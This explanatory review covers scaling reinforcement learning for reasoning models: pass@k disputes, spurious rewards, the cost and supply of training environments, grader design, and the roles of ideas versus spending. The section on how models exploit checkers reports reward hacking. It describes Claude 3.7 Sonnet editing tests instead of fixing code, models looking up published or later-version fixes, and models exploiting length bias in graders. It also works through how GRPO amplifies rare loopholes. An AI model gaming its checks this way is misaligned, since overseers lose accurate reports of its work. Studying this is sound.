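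The disagreement about what consumers will pay amounts to a few years' difference in timing. If they accept a tenfold higher price, efficiency gains have to provide the remaining factor of 100. That would take about four years at Ord's rate, or two to three at Epoch AI's if the savings it measures at a fixed level of ability also apply to the newest models.

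## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out existing ones

The cost of another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning matters only if more training can still improve the model. Reinforcement learning rewards attempts the model has already made, so it may only make a base model's rare successes common. In that case, gains would be limited to problems the base model can sometimes solve, and more spending would only bring laboratories to that limit sooner. If training also adds abilities, the gains could continue for as long as laboratories have suitable tasks and money.

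### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers study this question with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 18% in 10 attempts and 87% in 100. A problem that seems too hard for a model may therefore be one that it solves occasionally.

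Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@100 at the same time. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time, and reinforcement learning raises six of them to 90% but lowers the other four to zero. The average score in one attempt rises from 2% to 54%, which makes the model far more useful, but pass@100 falls from 87% to 60% because the model can no longer solve four of the problems.

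Lucky guesses also count as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses are almost certain to include the right answer.

### The dispute over pass@k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead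 at 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that the trained version solved.

The team read the chains of thought behind the base model's rarest successes to check whether they were guesses. The model had correctly answered seven very hard AIME problems, and its reasoning was sound in at least one attempt for five of them and unclear for one. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that most of these successes were not guesses.

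In another experiment, the team followed a 7-billion-parameter model through a longer GRPO run and tested it on 821 held-out competition problems:

| Training steps | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 150 steps, pass@256 had fallen by less than a point, and three of the other five algorithms tested ended level with the base model or slightly above it. The clear drop came later in training. By step 450, the model had seen each problem about 29 times, because each step used 128 problems from a set of only 2,000. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from overtraining on a small set of problems.

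Even if the base model sets the limit, this run stopped far short of it. Pass@1 rose by 18 points but was still 41 points below the base model's pass@256. Yue and colleagues found a gap of more than 40 points with all six algorithms and concluded that current methods make poor use of what the base model can do.

*ProRL* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about coverage, reporting that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve a wider range of problems. Cheng and colleagues, whose results broadly agree, say that large gains tend to appear where the base model initially solved few problems. Yue and colleagues mostly used mathematics benchmarks on which the base model already solved most problems at large k, which left little room for coverage to grow.

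The two results may also reflect different stages of training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved each one at least once in 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. Short training mainly taught the model to lay out its answers reliably, while longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning.

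### Rewards that carry no information

The strongest sign that some training only draws out existing abilities came from experiments with meaningless rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The first version of the paper also reported a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers.

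Random rewards should have no effect on average, because good and bad answers are equally likely to earn them. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to GRPO's clipping, which can strengthen habits the model already has. The DAPO team had found that the upper clipping limit holds back rare tokens but not common ones. Because of this difference, random updates do not cancel out exactly. One of this model's existing habits was reasoning in the style of computer code.

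*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had evidently seen many older test problems in pre-training, and almost any further training might help it recall the answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. On a benchmark from May 2025, Qwen's rate was zero.

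To avoid this problem, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and repeated the training. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, even beyond what the researchers took to be the base model's limit. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. The test covers only one narrow kind of problem, but it shows that a model can learn something from correct rewards that it can't learn from random ones.

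The choice of prompt also inflated the gains. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format sharply lowered the base model's starting score, so much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the format. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team changed only the prompt and raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least beat the base model with a good prompt, which requires no training.

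Researchers still disagree about why random rewards produce gains. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, notes that these gains largely vanished on AIME 2025 and that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. But it also cites work that found gains outside the Qwen family and calculated that the clipping effect is too small to explain them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether a mathematics instruction came with the string, which suggests that the instruction brings out useful behaviour and that some random updates then reinforce it.

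Whatever the cause, nearly three-quarters of the gain in the original experiment required no information about which answers were correct. The total gains reported in the Qwen-based algorithm papers of 2025 may likewise have depended only partly on that information. Those papers' comparisons between algorithms are more reliable, because every method started from the same model.

### Reweighting strategies

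Cheng and colleagues took up the pass@k dispute in October 2026 with newer models. Alongside their runs with Qwen3-14B-Base, they trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model that had already been through post-training, on the same mathematics problems. They then sampled 1,024 answers to each test problem:

| Model and benchmark | Pass@1, before and after (%) | Pass@1024, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
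| Qwen, MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |
| Gemma, MATH-500 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| Gemma, AIME 2024 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Coverage fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons but rose for both models on BoxNet, a reasoning task they rarely solved before training. In the Qwen run that included coding problems, BoxNet coverage rose further, to 67%.

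The AIME changes are weaker evidence than they look, because each comes from two problems and neither is statistically significant (p = 0.5). On AIME 2024, Qwen lost two problems after training, but the base model had solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. On AIME 2025, it gained two problems, one of which the trained model solved only once.

Success rates on some individual coding problems changed by much too much to be chance. On one problem, the base model succeeded in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but after training on mathematics and code it never succeeded, because every program it wrote was too slow. On another problem, successes rose from 0 to 74.

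For each of 240 questions, the team compared 16 answers from Qwen before mathematics training with 16 from after it. A separate language model grouped the answers by the main idea of the solution. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear among the base model's 16. On one coding question, for example, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search.

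A route missing from 16 samples is not necessarily new. If the base model uses a route 5% of the time, 16 samples have a 44% chance of missing it. The 12.7% therefore includes routes that were just uncommon in the base model, along with any that training added.

Cheng and colleagues explain gains and losses in coverage with a mathematical model in which the language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training on one set of problems changes how often it picks each strategy on similar problems. In the simplest case, it keeps the strategies that training supports most, drops the others, and leaves the relative odds among the survivors unchanged:

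chance of a valid strategy after training = base probability of strategies that are both kept and valid / base probability of all kept strategies

Training can raise or lower coverage without adding any new strategy. Suppose the base model picks strategies X, Y and Z with probabilities of 70%, 28% and 2%, and only Z solves a certain problem. If training eliminates X, the probabilities of Y and Z rise to 93% and 7%, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds (pass@100) rises from 87% to over 99%. If training eliminates Z instead, no number of attempts will solve the problem.

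This account reconciles Yue and colleagues' results with *ProRL*'s. However, it cannot show whether training ever creates a new strategy, because its mathematical model starts with a fixed list of strategies. The model also makes strong simplifying assumptions, such as that training problems have no features in common, and the main experiments ran for only 200 steps.

A controlled experiment in *Select and Improve* (2026) is consistent with this. The researchers fine-tuned models on forward solutions to modular arithmetic problems, backward solutions or both, and then applied reinforcement learning. Models fine-tuned on only one method generalized to somewhat longer problems, but their accuracy levelled off at about 60% (forward) or 50% (backward). The model fine-tuned on both did better, with reinforcement learning selecting a good strategy from those that fine-tuning had already supplied.

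### Whether better base models refill the pool

If earlier training supplies the strategies, more pre-training should make later reinforcement learning more productive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* tested this in chess, where researchers can control everything the model has seen. The models first learned from records of human games, and the reinforcement learning used puzzles that have one best move at each step. The team ran 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning and fitted this relationship:

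score = f(pre-training loss) + g(model size, pre-training tokens) × log₁₀(reinforcement learning compute / reference compute)

Models that predicted human moves more accurately after pre-training scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models pre-trained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and the correlation between this gain and the logarithm of pre-training tokens was 0.84. A 1-billion-parameter language model pre-trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text showed the same pattern.

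For the larger chess models, however, reinforcement learning barely changed pass@16, and more pre-training often raised it more. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The team takes the gains for unlikely correct moves as evidence that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen existing preferences. The starting model could still set the limit, though, because a move with a probability of 1% would appear at least once in 63% of sets of 100 attempts.

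These results suggest that each better base model allows new gains from reinforcement learning. The higher ceiling of Khatri and colleagues' larger model also suggests this. If so, the returns could last as long as base models keep improving, but they would depend on pre-training, where another tenfold increase in compute is expensive.

Laboratories can also expand the set of solutions available to reinforcement learning more cheaply, by first training a model on another model's output. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts per problem they measured. DeepSeek had likewise trained V3 on the output of an earlier R1 model. Solutions that one model rarely finds can thus become common in the next model before its reinforcement learning begins. It is unknown how many rounds of this would continue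 to produce gains.

### From small models to the frontier

Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, trained for a few hundred steps on mathematics or code. Leading companies use far more compute, larger models and more varied tasks. Outsiders cannot repeat the pass@k test on closed models because it requires the base model. Meta reports that Muse Spark's rate of success within 16 attempts was still rising on the training problems. This suggests that coverage need not stall early at that scale, but 16 attempts are too few to settle the dispute.

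Long tasks may also make it hard to distinguish drawing out an ability from adding one. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the base model gets each one right 80% of the time, and any mistake causes the whole task to fail. The model would complete the task about twice in ten billion attempts. If training raises the success rate to 99% per step, it would complete the task 37% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could usually do already, but a task that was practically impossible is now feasible.

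The small-model evidence for this effect is mixed. In *Select and Improve*, accuracy on problems of two to five steps carried over to problems of six to nine, but no further for models with a single strategy. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning improved the moves the models considered, but the models did not look further ahead and still struggled with lines of more than five moves. Yue and colleagues suggest that training on tasks with many rounds of interaction might get past the limit they found. A laboratory could not start with the 100-step task, since every rollout would fail. It would need shorter tasks and then a supply of steadily longer ones whose results a computer can check.

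## The supply of checkable tasks and the reach beyond them

Once a model reliably solves a problem, further reinforcement learning on it teaches the model almost nothing, so a lab that wants to spend more on training needs new or harder problems. Mathematics problems with known answers are easy to produce. Long software projects, office work and medicine are harder to turn into tasks, and a program often can't tell whether the result is good.

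### What a training environment contains

Laboratories call the setting for a rollout an environment. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at start-ups and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe it as the actions a model can take and whatever those actions affect, such as files or a simulated website. A task adds an instruction and a grader that scores the result. A mathematics problem needs almost no environment. For a coding task, the environment may be a copy of a software project with a known bug, and the grader runs tests that pass only if the model has fixed the bug. For office work, a company may build a working copy of a spreadsheet program, which can support hundreds of tasks.

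*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) describes a typical office task in which a purchasing manager asks whether his Asia-Pacific suppliers are meeting the standard this quarter. The model has to pick the right 96 deliveries out of an 800-row log, work out that 78 arrived on time, and find the company rule that requires 90%. A similar rule with an 85% threshold applies to something else and serves as a trap. The checker accepts an on-time rate within one percentage point of 81.25% and also tests whether the model found the correct rule and concluded that the suppliers fell short.

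*UI-Mate* (2026), which covers the training of models to operate graphical interfaces, sets a minimum condition for any checker:

checker(starting state) = 0 and checker(completed state) = 1

A checker can meet this condition and still be wrong. For example, if the task is to write a report, a checker that only looks for a file with the right name would accept an empty file. *UI-Mate* therefore stress-tests and repairs its checkers in a separate stage.

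### How a model uses up its tasks

GRPO-style training learns only from groups in which some attempts succeed and others fail. *CoScale-RL* (2026) gives a formula for the average number of useful rollouts when a model makes N attempts at a problem and solves it with probability p each time:

useful rollouts = N × [1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N]

Of 16 rollouts on a problem, about 4 are useful at a success rate of 2%, nearly all at 50%, 13 at 90%, and only 2 at 99%. A problem can therefore stay useful for a long time and then quickly lose most of its value as the success rate approaches 100%.

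Laboratories try to keep their tasks within the useful range of difficulty. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3% and suggested dropping a task at around 70%. *P1-VL* (2026) uses the same upper limit for physics problems. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any problem the model had solved at least 90% of the time, which raised the ceiling of their runs. But *MiMo* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that removing solved problems made training unstable in early tests. Xiaomi instead kept those problems in a separate pool and drew from it 10% of the time.

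A long training run can go through even a large public set many times. The longest ScaleRL run took 7,400 steps with 128 problems per step, or about 950,000 draws from a set of about 53,000 problems, so it used each problem about 18 times on average. Many collections also shrink before training starts. In *Tool-R0* (2026), where a model writes its own practice tasks, filtering reduces 10,000 candidates to 2,000.

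Problems that a model already solves still have some use in training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained small Qwen models only on competition problems that the models had solved in all eight attempts. Ordinary GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks from 35.8 to 38.7. The model could probably still fail some of the training problems, because a model that solves a problem 90% of the time will succeed in all eight attempts 43% of the time. When the team told the model to write wrong solutions in two of every eight rollouts, GRPO had failures to compare with the successes, and the average rose to 41.2. This method gets more training out of an existing problem set but does not supply tasks in new subjects.

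### What tasks cost

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task costs roughly $200 to $2,000, with rare software tasks at $20,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive rights raise prices four- or fivefold.

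Laboratories may accept such prices because training on a bad task wastes expensive compute. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the compute that a laboratory will soon spend on a single task:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts × 5 training runs = $2,400

Mechanize, which builds environments and would benefit from higher prices, predicted in August 2025 that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Its estimate uses the 64 rollouts from R1's training, but DeepSeek reports only 16 for R1-Zero, which would cut the estimate to $600. The estimate also counts only one pass through the tasks per run. A run like ScaleRL's makes many, which would raise it.

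Estimates of the market are hard to compare. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) cites a figure of at least $17 billion for the industry in which experts help train models by reinforcement learning. Mercor, a large supplier of such experts, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information. Neither figure separates environments from other expert work.

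Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments alone in the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts the company's spending on coding and computer-use environments at only tens of millions of dollars a year, though growing fast. Either amount is small compared with the $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026.

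Environments also lose value as models improve. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that suppliers therefore try to sell each one to as many laboratories as possible while it is still useful. Later buyers avoid paying for environments that turned out to be faulty, so they can spend less to start training in a domain than the first laboratory did.

### Tasks that models write

Models can write tasks for far less than people charge. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) reports generating 1,040 environments for $80 in model fees, about 8 cents each, and Noronha and colleagues report $2 to $4 per task for AutoGym. It is harder to make sure the tasks are difficult, solvable and correctly checked.

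In AutoGym, a model first writes a solution, the data it depends on and the criteria for checking it, then builds an environment that hides the relevant facts. This let Claude Sonnet 4.6 write tasks that the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 often failed. In the harder of two settings, Opus averaged below 0.3 on 39% of these tasks, compared with 21.5% of a set written by human experts.

Before repairs, 57% of the tasks counted as hard, but much of that difficulty came from faulty data or checkers. Even after repairs, only 10% were of medium difficulty, with average scores between 0.3 and 0.8. The generation cost excludes the time human inspectors spent checking every task the team kept.

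Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, tested whether generated tasks improve a model. They produced 3,255 tasks in which a model operates a computer through typed commands, keeping only those that OpenAI's o3 solved at least once in 16 attempts. This removed about half the candidates. They then trained three small models with PPO and tested them on held-out generated tasks and on TerminalBench 2.0, a set that people had written:

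| Model | Generated tasks, before and after (%) | TerminalBench 2.0, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 → 18.2 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 → 53.3 | 2.2 → 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, already fine-tuned on similar work | 42.6 → 59.0 | 1.1 → 6.7 |

The second model gained 43 points on generated tasks but about 1 point on TerminalBench. TerminalBench is much harder, which explains part of the gap, but the result also suggests that thousands of generated tasks can cover a fairly narrow range of skills. Filtering with o3 also removes every task that an existing model cannot solve, and those are the tasks that a laboratory with the strongest model most needs.

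### How far the gains spread

If training on a few subjects improved models at everything, laboratories would not need tasks for every kind of work. To look for such broad gains, Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on every benchmark for which it had scores for both. Scores were essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others. Reasoning models were far ahead on the mock AIME but barely ahead on a creative writing benchmark and on GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a photograph was taken.

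Ease of checking explains only part of this pattern. Creative writing is hard to score, but a program can easily score GeoBench, since the answer is a latitude and longitude. Weak image understanding or a lack of training on such tasks more likely explains the GeoBench results. Epoch AI also mentions a test of open-ended answers on which several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a larger non-reasoning model known for its writing.

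The 10% figure probably understates the share of work that has seen no gain. Benchmarks need answers that are easy to score, so they favour the tasks on which reasoning models do best, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Suppose reasoning training improves 95% of checkable tasks but only 50% of other tasks. About 10% of tasks would then show no gain in a collection where 90% are checkable, compared with 32% in a job where only 40% are.

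People who sell tasks also report limited transfer. The founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a product manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several laboratories, says some generalization happens "but there are fundamental limitations". Both companies sell more if every domain needs its own tasks, but the small TerminalBench gains also suggest that transfer is limited.

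### Rewards for work without a simple answer

When a program cannot check the result, laboratories can have another model grade the work against a rubric, or list of criteria. Patel and AJ (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI trained Deep Research, its tool for writing long research reports, partly in this way. OpenAI also had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for a medical benchmark. Expert time makes such rubrics expensive. Gold reports that Mercor pays some experts hundreds of dollars an hour.

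Mathematical proofs are a partial exception. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, but someone has to read a proof written in ordinary prose and follow its argument. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's 2025 work on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest that requires written proofs, as evidence that laboratories can extend reasoning training to work that is hard to check.

Training with model graders has had mixed results. In 2026, Yang and colleagues added a grader's score to the usual reward for correctness and compared the result with ordinary GRPO. A reward model raised the average benchmark score by 0.7 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 1.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter one. A model that judged the quality of the reasoning raised the smaller model's average by 1.1 points but lowered the larger model's by 0.5. When a judge rewarded unusual approaches,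 both models scored slightly lower than they had before any training. Every problem in this experiment had a known answer, so graders may do worse on tasks where they provide the only reward.

### How models exploit checkers

A checker can only measure signs of success, and training reinforces anything that produces those signs. A coding model rewarded for passing a set of tests may learn to pass them without writing good code. Patel and AJ report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing its program. Barber and Denain's interviewees describe models that search for a published solution or read a later version of the project, which already contains the fix. Models can also exploit model graders, which tend to give longer answers higher scores.

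Very hard tasks are especially vulnerable to loopholes. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem honestly but finds a loophole in 1% of attempts. About 15% of groups of 16 attempts will include at least one that uses the loophole. If exactly one does, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.9, more than twice the +1.73 for a correct answer to a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time. The loophole then becomes more common, and later groups reinforce it further.

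Patel and AJ report that Anthropic reduced this behaviour in Claude 4 by improving its environments, clarifying the rewards and monitoring the model. Barber and Denain found that it was still a top concern in the industry, because a reliable grader takes many rounds of testing and repair.

### New domains and rising costs

An optimist can argue that every new domain offers another supply of easy gains, because models start out weak there and improve a lot from the first tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that demand for office tasks was about to "explode". Better models also help write new tasks and grade the results.

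The opposing argument is that laboratories started with the cheapest domains. Mathematics needs almost no environment and coding environments are fairly cheap, but a good copy of an office product can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Tasks are also getting longer. Erdil and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the length of models' transcripts grows fivefold a year, which raises the compute needed for each attempt. Suppliers also struggle to manage large numbers of experts and check their work, and one founder called maintaining quality at scale the "number one bottleneck".

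The evidence on prices supports the second argument, but money is not yet the main limit. At $2,000 per task, a set as large as ScaleRL's would cost $106 million, or 0.6% of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026. Ten such sets would cost about 6% of that spending, and a hundred would cost more than half. Spending on tasks is therefore another case of catch-up scaling.

Because transfer is limited, laboratories may have to pay for many domains separately, and reliable checkers will be hardest to build for work that depends on judgment. In AI research, for example, a checker can score an attempt to train a small language model faster by timing it, and Barber and Denain report that one company already pays people to build environments for such tasks. A checker for whether a research question was worth asking is much harder to build.

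## New ideas or late spending on a neglected input

Before 2024, laboratories spent very little on compute or tasks for reinforcement learning for reasoning. To tell how much of the later progress came from raising that spending and how much from better methods, an analyst would need to know how good models would be if laboratories had used 2024 methods with 2026 budgets, or 2026 methods with 2024 budgets. Neither happened. Late spending explains most of the progress if the first combination would have produced models about as good as today's, and new ideas explain most of it if the second would have.

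### How the order of counting changes the answer

The figures in this table are invented. They express performance as a multiple of pre-training compute, with the laboratories of 2024 at 1.

| | 2024 budget | 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 methods | 1 | 10 |
| 2026 methods | 3 | 30 |

The total gain is 29 units. An analyst who counts methods first credits them with 2 units, or 7%. An analyst who counts spending first credits spending with 9 units and methods with the remaining 20, or 69%.

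Logarithms solve this problem as long as each effect is a fixed multiple. The share of methods is then log 3 / log 30, or 32%, in either order. But better methods may be worth more at larger budgets. If the 2026 methods triple performance at the old budget but multiply it by ten at the new one, the bottom right figure becomes 100, and the order matters again:

methods counted first: log 3 / log 100 = 24%

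methods counted last: log 10 / log 100 = 50%

A common compromise is the Shapley value, which averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added, and here gives 37%. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* used it to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data. It is a reasonable way to share credit, but it does not show what would have happened in either of the missing situations.

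Public data on released models cover only the top left and bottom right of such a table. Ho makes the same point in his review for Epoch AI, noting that these data cannot show how GPT-4 would have performed with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day.

### The case for a new idea

The step from GPT-4o to o1 is the best evidence that the gains came from a new idea, because it improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, and it probably took less than 20% more training compute. Lack of money can hardly explain why nobody took that step sooner. At $2 per GPU-hour, the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero cost about $200,000. The base model cost far more, but OpenAI already had GPT-4 by March 2023, eighteen months before it released o1.

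Researchers had also tried something very similar with little success. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, March 2024) reported experiments on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The models practised on grade-school problems and earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. With PPO, the smaller model's score rose from 41% to 44%. The team did better with a simpler method, expert iteration, in which they sampled 96 solutions to each question, fine-tuned the original model on the correct ones, and repeated the cycle. This raised the smaller model to 48% and the larger one from 48% to 53%, but the gains stopped after two rounds, so a bigger budget would have added almost nothing in this set-up. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the models explored little beyond the solutions they could already produce.

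In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) thinks that few recent algorithmic changes had a massive impact, but he puts the switch to RLVR at the top of his list of exceptions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* places RLVR among the changes that can't be properly measured as efficiency gains. If no affordable amount of pre-training could have given GPT-4o the same abilities, equating RLVR with a tenfold increase in compute understates its importance.

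### The case for late spending

Most of the method had nevertheless been published by early 2024. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on thousands of questions, fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. They showed that this loop approximates a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. R1-Zero was trained with nearly the same objective, though it also learned from failed attempts. *STaR* brought a model with 6 billion parameters to 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, about the same score as a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

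Another precursor, process supervision, trains a second model to grade each step of a solution. Havrilla and colleagues cite examples from 2022 and 2023, including one that used such a grader as the reward for PPO. Process supervision was more elaborate than the answer checks that later worked. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, but its results were modest until the company applied it to a much stronger model.

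The DeepSeek team's own explanation also suggests that the gains came more from spending than from new ideas. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the key to drawing out a base model's potential is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute. A laboratory can buy or build all three without inventing a new algorithm.

OpenAI's o3 followed o1 after about four months, with ten times the compute and no publicly known change of method. The improvement looks like the result of late spending alone, but OpenAI has disclosed too little to confirm this. Epoch AI concedes that new data or algorithms may have caused most of the progress in reasoning models.

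It is also unclear whether the methods of 2024 could have made good use of much larger budgets. The GRPO-like baseline that Khatri and colleagues tested soon became unstable, although DeepSeek ran its own version of GRPO for far longer. If large runs needed later fixes, some of the gains that seem to come from spending depended on new ideas.

A new idea, or at least the discovery that a simple old one worked, best explains o1. Spending is the more likely explanation for the step from o1 to o3. An analyst who measures gains from early 2024 will therefore attribute a larger share of them to ideas than one who measures from o1.

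### Why laboratories had neglected it

One explanation is that earlier base models were too weak for reinforcement learning to work well. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts will contain a success to learn from. If it solves the problem 15% of the time, 93% of groups will. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2 could not start improving even on arithmetic. GPT-J, a larger model, at first solved less than 1% of two-digit additions, but after 16 rounds of training it reached 89.5% on sums of one to five digits.

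Success rates cannot be the whole explanation, because the Llama 2 models already solved more than 40% of their problems and still stopped improving. They may have lacked useful behaviours to reinforce, such as checking a step or trying another approach. DeepSeek-V3-Base may have learned these from the mathematics and code in its pre-training text. If weak base models were the obstacle, other inputs may become useful as models improve, and laboratories should retest discarded ideas on each new generation. They would then have a fairly good chance of finding another neglected input, but it would depend on expensive progress in pre-training.

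Missing infrastructure may be another reason. DeepSeek's GRPO experiment in 2024 limited rollouts to 1,024 tokens. R1-Zero started with a limit of 32,768, and its performance jumped when the team doubled that limit late in training. Long rollouts need fast generation, plenty of memory and a way to keep hardware busy. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that the team did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and that R1 was not much better than V3 at such work. Obstacles like this are easy to see in advance, so anyone looking for the next neglected input could start with tasks that are too slow or awkward to train on today. Gains on those tasks would probably arrive gradually as engineers removed the obstacles.

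It is harder to believe that researchers simply overlooked reinforcement learning, because they had suspected for years that it would help language models reason. They may instead have given up on the simple version too early. A team that saw a gain of five points on a small model had little reason to try the same thing on a model a hundred times more expensive. If so, old papers with equally modest results may contain other ideas worth trying on larger models, but nobody knows how many. In early 2025, Epoch AI suggested that training models to work together in groups might be a similar opportunity.

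The published experiments best support the view that reasoning training came late because earlier base models were too weak and small tests gave discouraging results. They fit Ho's suspicion, in his review for Epoch AI, that reasoning training would have done little for GPT-2. If so, someone could have had the idea then but would have needed a larger model to show that it worked.

### What the replications show

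Other companies caught up quickly. DeepSeek previewed R1 in November 2024, two months after o1, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported on its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in January 2025, according to the references in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025). OpenAI had not published its algorithm, so both companies had to find a workable method with little to go on beyond o1's results. They may have started work before o1 appeared.

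Other teams knew that the approach worked, but the right version was not obvious to them. In late 2024, some were still publishing work on tree search as a way to match o1. DeepSeek also abandoned two approaches early in the project, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, so the first success may have taken more than a year, compared with a few months for some of the teams that followed.

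After DeepSeek published its method in January 2025, small teams could train useful models in a few hundred GPU-hours. Matching DeepSeek's results took longer, and the DAPO team's first attempt fell well short. A setting reported in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* may explain part of the gap. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the clipping parameter ε to 10 instead of the usual 0.2, so a token's probability could rise elevenfold before clipping excluded it from the update. According to the paper, lower values cut off updates for many tokens and make the model worse. The DAPO and MiniMax teams had to discover this problem themselves.

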